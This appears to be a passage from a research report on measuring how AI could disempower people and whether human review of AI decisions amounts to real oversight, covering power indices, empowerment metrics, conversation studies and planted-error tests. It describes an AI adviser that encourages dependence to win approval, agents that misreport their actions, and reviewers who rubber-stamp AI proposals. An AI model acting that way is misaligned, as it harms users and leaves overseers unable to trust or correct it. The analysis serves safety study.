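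However, 40 agencies could rent the same model while each writes its own rules about who is eligible. *Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the infrastructure an AI agent runs on, the data it reasons from, and the objective it pursues. In this example, infrastructure would be concentrated and objectives dispersed. If the supplier withdrew the model, all 40 agencies would have to find another way to work, but a badly written rule would harm only one agency's claimants. An analyst could calculate a separate index for each of the three.

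The power to set objectives can become concentrated without anyone intending it. *Agentic AI* says a system's priorities lie partly in its default settings, and treats a platform's choice of what its recommendations should maximise as political. If none of the 40 agencies changed the supplier's defaults, the supplier would in effect have chosen the priorities for all of them.

The Herfindahl index also does not account for voting rules. It is 0.39 for the council with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and 0.33 for a council with three equal shares, although the members have equal power in both. The index is better suited to showing how many decisions depend on the same system than who would win a disagreement.

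### AI systems, or the people who direct them

Suppose the AI with three votes on the agency's board does whatever the head of its supplier asks. Every number in the AI's column of the table stays the same, but a person now has 70% of the power. Or suppose one official abolishes the board and decides everything alone. That official is then the only decisive coalition, so a measure of how many of the coalition's members are human would show no loss of human control.

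*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes power concentrating in a few actors from humans in general losing influence. A concentration index can't distinguish the two if it treats an AI system as just another owner of votes, and an index of AI's share leaves out how the rest is divided among humans.

A risk model needs to report both the share of power held by AI systems that no person can redirect and the concentration of power among people, after assigning each remaining AI system's votes to whoever can direct it. If the supplier's head directs the AI, the first figure is zero and that one person has 70% of the power. If nobody can change what the AI does, the first figure is 70% and the three officials share the other 30% equally. Competition law or public ownership might help in the first case, but neither would be much use against an AI system that nobody could direct.

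Assigning the votes could be the hardest part. A company may own an AI system and have the legal right to change it without understanding it well enough to do so. An agency may write an AI system's instructions while the supplier controls its training. Analysts who disagree about who is in charge will get different figures from the same facts.

Power could move to a few people even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes lasting economic dominance. A leader can use customer data to improve its systems and spend its profits on infrastructure that rivals lack. In the simulations, rivals catch up if technology spreads easily enough. But if these feedback effects pass critical thresholds, even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, without AI that improves itself. The study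 also finds that a rival gains much more by acting while the gap is small, which is a reason to track concentration well before it is alarming. However, the simulations concern competition between economies and don't estimate how many people would have a say in either one.

AI agents could concentrate power or spread it, depending on who has them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how wealthy people could use premium agents to get better results from courts, hospitals and public offices. If governments began designing services for agents, people without one would be at a disadvantage. But widely available agents could make it easier for ordinary people to coordinate and take part in politics. In that case, the measured concentration of power among people might fall while the measured share of decisions made by AI systems rose.

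In other cases, nobody gains. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* gives the example of nations in an endless arms race that none of them wanted. Suppose three AI companies of equal size would all like to slow down, but only if the others do. Their Herfindahl index is 0.33 whether or not they can reach an agreement. Coleman's power to act, the share of possible coalitions that can bring about a decision, is more informative here. If any two companies could impose a slowdown on the third, half of the eight possible coalitions could force one. If all three have to agree, only one of the eight can, and if ten companies all had to agree, it would be one in 1,024.

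### Where nobody votes

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. The metrics work best where there is a list of participants, a list of options and a rule that connects them, as in boards, courts and parliaments. These bodies would be the natural place to begin the "agency audits" that RAND is developing to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

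Voting rules leave out much of what can influence a decision. Napel observes that friendships, rhetorical skill and how interests align can matter more than the voting rule. Coleman says that his analysis of formal power gives no basis for predicting behaviour, although it is a useful input to predictions. Sienicki and Sienicki, discussing permanent disempowerment, warn that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. For example, a board of five officials who always signed what the AI drafted would still have ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans.

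Asking who can block an outcome, instead of who can decide it, extends the model to some kinds of informal power. A coalition can block an outcome if the others can't bring it about without its members. Suppose a port employs 10,000 dockers and has to close if 3,000 of them strike. Any 3,000 dockers are then a blocking coalition, even though no formal rule gives them that power. If the port automates and can run without any dockers, those coalitions disappear. The dockers can still vote in elections, so a measure based on electoral rules would show no change. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose leverage when the state no longer needs their labour concerns blocking coalitions of this kind.

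The 3,000 is an estimate, however, because someone has to judge how many absences the port could withstand, perhaps from the record of earlier strikes, and whether managers could find replacements. One could make similar estimates for tax strikes, consumer boycotts and mass resignations, but with less evidence. The method doesn't work for outcomes that nobody decides, such as which ideas people find persuasive or which language their children grow up speaking. AI systems could come to shape both, but no one could list the coalitions that control these outcomes now.

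## What people can still achieve

Measures of voting power describe who settles a question. On another view, control is the ability to set goals and reach them, whoever makes the decisions along the way. On that view, a tenant who lets an AI system argue with her landlord keeps control if she can decide she wants the boiler repaired and get it repaired.

Chin and colleagues defend this view with the example of a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry after a great harvest. A goal counts only if people can reliably attain it, which excludes winning the lottery, and only if it wouldn't happen regardless of what they did, which excludes the sunrise. The second condition matters for the rich country that cannot change course, because if its citizens would prosper whatever they did, their prosperity is no evidence that they have control.

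### Four conditions for control

Suppose the benefits agency's goal is to pay every valid claim within two weeks. Chin and colleagues' definition then leads to four conditions:

- The officials can set goals and change them, including dropping a target that has become harmful.
- They have a working control loop. They sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and look again. If an AI-written report hides the backlog, the loop fails at the first step.
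- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever upsets their plans. (The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.) Caseworkers who cope in a normal month may be overwhelmed if AI tools help people send in ten times as many claims.
- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. If the agency pays its supplier for closing cases quickly, the supplier's system may reject valid claims.

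Chin and colleagues illustrate a failure of the third condition with the example of courts receiving more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. Their example for the fourth is the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

Whether someone has control also depends on the person and the goal. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how its drivers take each corner. A driver who must follow a route chosen by software may lose control over the working day while the company gains control over deliveries.

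The definition gives a yes or a no for one goal and one way of pursuing it. An analyst could turn this into a number by listing people's goals and counting how many they can reach, but someone with modest aims would then appear to have more control than someone with ambitious ones. Formal measures of power avoid this problem by considering many goals a person might have.

### Measuring the loss of two options out of four

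Suppose the agency lets a claimant choose between a weekly payment, rent paid straight to her landlord, a training course and a grant to start a business. If an AI system then takes over applications and offers only the payment and the rent, she loses two of the four outcomes she could reach before.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring the information that an agent's actions carry into the future:

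empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent later perceives, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The claimant's choice is like a coded message to herself. Four distinguishable results can carry 2 bits and two can carry 1 bit, so she loses 1 bit. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the idea, describes it as combining influence over the world with the ability to perceive that influence, so an effect she never notices does not add to her empowerment.

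Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to acquire power, but their measure can describe a person too. It averages the best result attainable over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

A goal is a function R that gives every state a value. V*(s) is the most value that someone starting in state s could collect under that goal, with each later step discounted by a factor γ, and E averages over goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the value of the present state, which the person can no longer affect. Suppose the claimant is equally likely to value each outcome at any number between 0 and 1. The best of four outcomes is then worth 0.80 on average, and the best of two is worth 0.67. Going from four outcomes to two therefore reduces her POWER by a sixth, although it halves her empowerment.

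Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from how likely people are to attain a goal if they pursue it:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability of attaining goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The result is 2 bits when four goals are certain to be attained and 1 bit when only two are.

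The measures disagree more when the options are unreliable or confusing:

| The claimant's situation | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable options | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Two reliable options | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Four options, but half of all applications fail and bring nothing | 1 bit | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| Four reliable options behind unlabelled buttons | 2 bits | 0.80 | −2 bits |

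The last row illustrates the main objection to counting options. If she has to guess which button brings the training course, she has a one-in-four chance of getting it, the same as if a machine chose for her at random. Empowerment does not reflect this because the four buttons still have four different effects, and neither does POWER, because it assumes that she acts optimally, as if she knew what each button did.

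Wrong labels are worse than missing ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an interface can give a person a great deal of empowerment even when no goal is attainable. The extra influence may also be over things that matter to none of the person's possible goals, as when an agency lets claimants choose from a thousand typefaces for their letters. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared measures in random simulated environments, the scores were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

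Too many options can also reduce people's power if they make mistakes. Under Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, someone who picks the right option from six about 60% of the time would pick the right one from 50 only about 13% of the time. Moving from six options to 50 would lower that person's power from 1.1 bits to −0.2 but raise their empowerment from 2.6 bits to 5.6.

All this depends on which goals the analyst includes. Turner and colleagues point out that under a distribution of goals that rewards only being shut down, an agent has the most POWER when it is shut down. If the agency assumed that nobody wants training or a business, removing those options would register as no loss. Counting every goal equally doesn't solve the problem. If the training option covered 20 courses and each counted as a separate goal, the claimant would start with 23 goals instead of four, and she would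 lose 3.5 bits instead of 1 from the same change to her application form.

Heitzig and Potham's scores, which are in bits, can fall below zero, so they are not on a ratio scale. The sum inside the logarithm is a better candidate for a loss measure. It works as an effective number of attainable goals and is zero when no goal is attainable. In the table it would be 4, 2, 1 and 0.25.

Calculating what people can still achieve requires knowing what would happen if they pursued goals that they may never pursue. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of the measure in a small grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. A robot trained only to increase the human's power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the human wanted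 to go. The measure therefore rewarded what looks like real help, but a person's life has many more possible futures to calculate than a small grid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a more practical check for deployed systems, comparing how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often they would by chance. The benefits agency could do this from its records of what claimants asked for and what they received.

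### The cost of relying on an adviser

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines an index of the value a person loses by relying on an AI adviser and divides it into three parts.

A man could at first have secured a result worth 100 to him. He then sold his house on his adviser's recommendation, and by himself he could now secure only 80. Because he habitually follows the advice, he could be sure of only 60 if the adviser turned against him. The advice is actually fairly good, and he can expect 75.

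index = 20 (past steering) + 20 (lost guarantee) − 15 (credit for good advice) = 25

That equals the 100 he could have had minus the 75 he can expect. The index can be negative if the adviser leaves him better off than he would have been alone.

The paper treats reliance as a state variable, ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser's recommendations. Reliance rises when the adviser's messages encourage dependence and can fade with disuse. In the smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0, and would always choose the hard one without advice. If the adviser recommends the easy task, the person gets 1 − ε per round on average.

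In the paper's model, training rewards the adviser for approval, and people who rely on it more also approve more. Encouraging dependence lowers approval a little at first and raises it more later. With the paper's numbers, the later gain outweighs the early loss if reliance is reset to zero every 16 rounds, but not if it is reset every 15. With no resets, the adviser would encourage dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice and could be sure of only 53% of what they could get alone. A safety check at launch would have found no reliance and no loss.

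This result depends on several assumptions. The person's goals stay fixed. The adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, including carrying on as before, so extra reliance never improves the worst case. When people don't follow the advice, they act as if they hadn't heard it. This excludes a driver who hears "turn left", infers that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. Such a driver may keep more power than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the loss of unaided skill, which would reduce people's power further.

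The credit for good advice can hide dependence. If the adviser were excellent, the credit could cancel out the other two terms, and the index would show no loss even if the man did everything he was told. The lost guarantee would still be large, because it measures what the adviser could do to him, whether or not the adviser ever does it. This makes the lost guarantee similar to Bales's idea of domination, and is a good reason to report the terms separately. But each term requires an estimate of what a particular person could have secured alone, and the paper uses a model rather than measurements of real people.

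### Rates from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, measures real people's use of AI. In the paper, someone is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, an AI assistant might convince someone that a threatened forest is only scrubland, press them to put economic needs above conservation, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

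This definition concerns what happens to people within their circumstances, not how many options they have. Even a prisoner can understand their situation and act on their own values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count if the person now has GPS. The claimant's loss of two of her four options would not count either, as long as she understood what had happened and chose between the other two by her own values.

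Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for reality distortion would be severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and the potential for action distortion would be severe if a user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

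| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
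| Signs that a user's value judgements had been distorted | None found |

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was much more common and varied by subject. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and fewer than 1% of those about software development. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Such users' conversations were more likely to have disempowerment potential.

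These are real frequencies, but most of the events counted are only potential losses. The study compares them to a doctor's control over prescriptions, which gives the doctor power over a patient but harms the patient only if the doctor misuses it. The signs of actual disempowerment are closer to a loss, but they are detected only if users mention them in the same conversation. Some users sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others may have felt the same and never mentioned it, so the researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds.

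The severe rates are also less certain than the sample size suggests. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it would accept a severe rating for a conversation that a person rated moderate. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the classifier rated one in 20 of those as severe, these mistakes alone would add 0.05 percentage points, most of the 0.076% reported for reality distortion. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would lower the reported rates. The researchers warn against reading the figures as precise.

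To measure the trend, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain the whole increase. New models may have contributed, or people may have become more willing to confide in an AI system. Better models may also have produced fewer ordinary failures for users to complain about, leaving disempowering conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

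Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average, even when they seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs. The exception was conversations after which users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of control.

The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It can't show whether 100 severe conversations involved 100 people or one person who kept coming back, or how much anyone lost as a result.

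### When people's goals change

An AI system could improve people's record of reaching their goals by changing what they want. Suppose the agency's system persuades the claimant that she never really wanted the training course. She then asks only for the weekly payment and gets it, so she counts as having reached all her goals.

The advice-channel index would show a loss here because it values everything by her original goals. It would also show one if she had learned that the course was badly taught and sensibly changed her mind. POWER and the measure by Heitzig and Potham can instead miss a loss. They cover goals she might have, so her score would stay the same if the system talked her out of every ambition but left the options on the form.

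*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to the right test by assessing whether a judgement is authentic to the person's values. It found no actual cases of judgements that failed this test, but the researchers don't take that as evidence that there were none. People may recognise only years later that a judgement didn't reflect their values, as some do after a bad relationship.

The measures can even give opposite results. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system designed to increase human power might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. For example, it might tell each of two suspicious neighbours that the other was eager to cooperate. The neighbours' power would increase on Heitzig and Potham's measure, but under the definition in *Who's in Charge?* they would be more disempowered.

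### Adding up individuals

To combine many people's scores, someone has to decide how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham use

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0, while one person with 2 bits and another with none have a total of −0.3.

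Suppose someone has 1 bit, a choice between two certain outcomes, and loses it. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for that loss. But if two others each went from 1 bit to 3, the total would rise. ξ would have to be about 20 to ensure that gains to a million such people could never outweigh the loss. Data can't settle the right value of ξ, because choosing it is a judgment about fairness.

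The formula's total also depends on population size. If a country's population doubled and everyone kept the same options, the total would fall by one bit. A model that measured loss by this total would have to correct for births and migration before attributing any change to AI.

People's options also depend on what others do, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Suppose 1,000 claimants could apply for ten places on a training course. Because few of them usually want a place, each can reasonably count the course among her options, but at most ten can take it. Adding up their individual options would count the same ten places 1,000 times.

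Individual scores can also miss power that people have only as a group. In a town of 10,000 voters, one vote almost never decides who becomes mayor. If an AI system started appointing the mayor at random, each resident's influence over the result would fall only slightly, to zero. Heitzig and Potham's individual scores would hardly change, because they average over everything the other residents might want. But the residents as a group would have lost the power to choose their mayor.

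Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring a group's power by the goals its members could attain together. Chin and colleagues likewise apply their four conditions separately to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. Measuring group power would capture the lost election, but an analyst would have to choose which groups and which shared goals to count.

The rates in *Who's in Charge?* are also hard to scale up to a society, because the effect depends on whether the distortions point the same way. Suppose AI assistants changed the vote of one voter in 100. The changes would cancel out if they went equally in both directions, but they would overturn a result of 50.5% to 49.5% if they all went from the winner to the loser. The number of affected conversations could be the same in both cases.

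## Whether a human check amounts to control

A signature on a file does not show whether the caseworker would stop a bad proposal or would sign whatever the AI produced. Several measures of control depend on knowing which is true. The unsupervised decision share requires a score for how effective each check is, and the 30% used for the benefits agency was only an assumption. A count of decisive coalitions assigns the same power to a board member who reads the papers as to one who never opens them.

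### What a reviewer needs

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in an automated decision. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

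Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's AI agents make such conditions hard to meet. Between them, Crick, the committee and Mitchell and colleagues name five:

- Time. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can read them, and users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention.
- Information. A reviewer needs to see the evidence as well as the AI's account of it, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.
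- Competence. A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and relying on AI can erode that knowledge.
- Independence. People tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. They also have a reason to agree if they benefit from approving it, as a caseworker would whose bonus depended on closing cases.
- Authority. The reviewer must be able to say no, and the organisation must act on it.

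An effective human check requires several things, including time and access to information, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A caseworker with all day to review a decision can't find an error that shows up only in a database she has no permission to open.

Official rules often take these conditions for granted. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and warned that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest kind of oversight, which turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of work is high.

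An organisation could satisfy all five conditions on paper and still have reviewers who miss most errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that itself needs testing.

### Approval rates and review times

How often reviewers overrule the AI is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss. Suppose the AI in one office is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewers catch every error. In another office, the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewers catch 30% of the errors. Reviewers in both offices overrule the AI in 3% of cases, but the second office lets through 70 bad decisions per thousand, while the first lets through none.

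The 97% approval rate for Claude Code has the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the rate at 93%. Since then, Claude may have made fewer bad requests, users may have become less attentive, or both.

Changes over a short period are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a reviewer disagrees less often as time passes or as the work gets more complex, and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. If a caseworker overrules the AI in 6% of cases before lunch and 1% by five o'clock, the caseworker is probably checking less carefully, since the AI is unlikely to have improved within the day.

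Review time is a weak proxy for the quality of a check. A very short time is a sign of a poor check, since nobody can check a 30-page medical file in four seconds, but a long time is little evidence of a careful one. The benefits agency's caseworkers have about 48 minutes for each review, more than the half hour they would need to settle the case themselves, yet they could spend all of it reading the AI's summary and never open the claimant's file.

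Both indicators also lose their value if managers reward reviewers for meeting targets on them, an instance of Goodhart's law. Reviewers who must overrule the AI in 5% of cases to earn a bonus can reject 5% arbitrarily. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could reuse to judge performance.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

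A planted-error test avoids the ambiguity because the testers know which proposals are wrong. Suppose they plant errors in 200 of the AI's proposals at the benefits agency and the caseworkers catch 60. The estimated detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. If every decision counts equally, that interval implies that the agency's unsupervised share is between 93% and 95%. Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 900 planted errors.

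The testers also need to measure how often caseworkers reject unaltered proposals, because a caseworker who rejected 30% of all proposals at random would also catch about 60 of the 200 errors.

Planners often have to guess what share of errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in US food benefits, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When reviewers look only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 21 do if they correct all of them. The difference is fairly small, but the AI in this simulation points reviewers to the suspect cases, while someone approving an AI's own proposals has to find the mistakes without that help.

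### How well people catch AI mistakes

Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it made automated checks the default in Claude Code. It recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests.

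People blocked six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approvals, and the poor result for manual approvals supported that decision. Even so, the command was meant to be obvious, and more people would probably have approved a subtler one.

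Specialists do better but still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, so an error they missed usually didn't change their verdict.

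Wrong advice changed radiologists' verdicts in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
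|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study shows that many readers who could rate a mammogram correctly gave up the right answer when the AI suggested another. It doesn't show how many mistakes would occur in a hospital, because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made them less accurate than they were without it.

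One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. An agency that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore choose a design that led reviewers to rely too much on the AI.

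Two randomised trials in medicine are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the AI identified most hallucinations, and together they and the AI made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it would leave out any hallucination they all missed.

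In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared two sets of notes, one from doctors who had an AI chatbot's help and one from doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI. The result is a good sign that doctors think independently in real consultations, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

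The results vary too much for an analyst to apply one effectiveness score everywhere. The share of planted errors that people caught ranged from about 5% for tired testers approving commands to 55% for experts facing large mistakes. A figure for the benefits agency would have to come from its own caseworkers doing their usual work at their usual pace.

Some people expect reviewers to improve as they get used to AI agents, as people did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act while carrying out a plan the person must keep track of. Anthropic's test supports their worry about fatigue within a session, but it can't show whether the same people would review better after a year.

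### How much of the outcome the reviewer explains

A reviewer can also matter by contributing something the AI didn't. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this contribution:

human responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, in bits, before anyone sees the output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty afterwards. Human responsibility is zero if the output always determines the decision, and 100% if the decision is unrelated to the output.

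Suppose the agency's AI recommends paying half of all disputed claims and refusing the other half, and a caseworker follows 90% of its recommendations of each kind. Before seeing the recommendation, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the caseworker's decision. About 0.47 bits remain afterwards, so the caseworker's responsibility is about 47%.

Douer and Meyer calculated how much responsibility people would have if they made the best possible use of a machine's advice. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at sorting cases into two categories, human responsibility fell below 20%. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can therefore contribute little, because agreeing with the machine is usually the best choice.

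*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tests a model of human responsibility on 60 students. The students sorted factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green light showed a machine's verdict. When students who could barely tell the items apart worked with an accurate machine, their best strategy would have given them 12% of the responsibility, but they took 46%. Together with the machine, they were worse at detecting defects than the machine was alone.

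If responsibility were the measure of control, these students would have had more control than they should have wanted. Their 46% was a mistake if control matters only for its results. Someone who values control for its own sake could accept slightly worse sorting, though it's hard to see why anyone would value it that way in a task like sorting rectangles.

The measure doesn't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. A caseworker who tossed a coin and ignored the AI would have 100% of the responsibility. If the AI were wrong in 3% of cases of each kind, a caseworker who corrected every error would have 19%, and so would one who overruled the same number of sound proposals. In this example, responsibility depends only on how often the caseworker overrules the AI, so it has the same ambiguity as the override rate. The measure also ignores the stakes of each decision. A reviewer who stopped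 one disastrous decision in 10,000 and approved the rest would have about 0.15% of the responsibility.

The measure is more useful when several answers are reasonable, because there may be no error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such a case, in which fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned to favour a particular option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, this result can't be explained by the agent matching what the analysts already preferred.

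If each choice had two options and the agent favoured each equally often, analysts who ignored it would have matched it 50% of the time. Matching it 86% of the time would mean that about 72% of their choices would have followed the agent whichever option it favoured. The analysts' responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure would still be 58%, which looks much better, but that figure is a share of the uncertainty and shouldn't be read as the share of decisions that people made for themselves.

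### Whether being able to step in is enough

Approving every action may be the wrong standard for human control. On this view, someone has effective oversight if they watch an agent and can stop it when it matters. Experienced Claude Code users in an Anthropic study approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same result less favourably, reporting that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Experienced users interrupt about four more times in every 100 turns than new users do. They may be more vigilant, but they may also set harder tasks on which the agent makes more mistakes. If the agent went wrong twice as often, equally vigilant users would interrupt it about twice as often.

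Other records suggest that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in real use, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, even when they relied on the agent to write all the code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users could seldom rely on it to raise a problem.

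This evidence rules out the idea that most users accept whatever the agent does. But it doesn't include the problems users missed, and the ability to intervene is useful only while the user is watching the agent.

Setting limits in advance reduces the need for human attention. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software company, argues that people should decide beforehand what an AI system may do, have the software enforce those limits, and keep a record of what the system does within them. This works well for dangers that people can list. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a customer database works even when nobody is watching. Such limits wouldn't help a claimant who was refused because the agency's AI misread a medical letter, since the AI is allowed to refuse claims.

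The power to intervene protects people from mistakes of that kind only when somebody notices the mistake, objects and gets the decision changed in time. If a reviewer notices 60% of errors, objects to 80% of those and gets the decision changed in time in half of those cases, the check corrects 24% of errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

### A test that could settle it

To test whether caseworkers are checking proposals or just signing them, the agency could mix 200 proposals containing planted errors and 200 unaltered ones into their normal work, without telling them when, and examine the final decisions. A second team would know which proposals had been altered and would correct any planted error before it reached a claimant.

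If the caseworkers rejected 60 altered proposals and 10 unaltered ones, they would be providing some oversight. If they rejected 60 of each, they would be doing no better than chance, and if they rejected almost none of either, they would be approving proposals without checking them. The testers would also have to follow each rejection to the final decision. If managers reversed half of the 60 correct rejections, the check would be 15% effective and the agency's unsupervised share would be 97% rather than 94%.

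If the caseworkers caught all 200 planted errors, the testers could be 95% confident that caseworkers miss no more than about 1.5% of similar errors, but they would learn almost nothing about kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant. The *EduPanel* experts caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones, so a result can be misleading even if real errors differ from the planted ones only in size.

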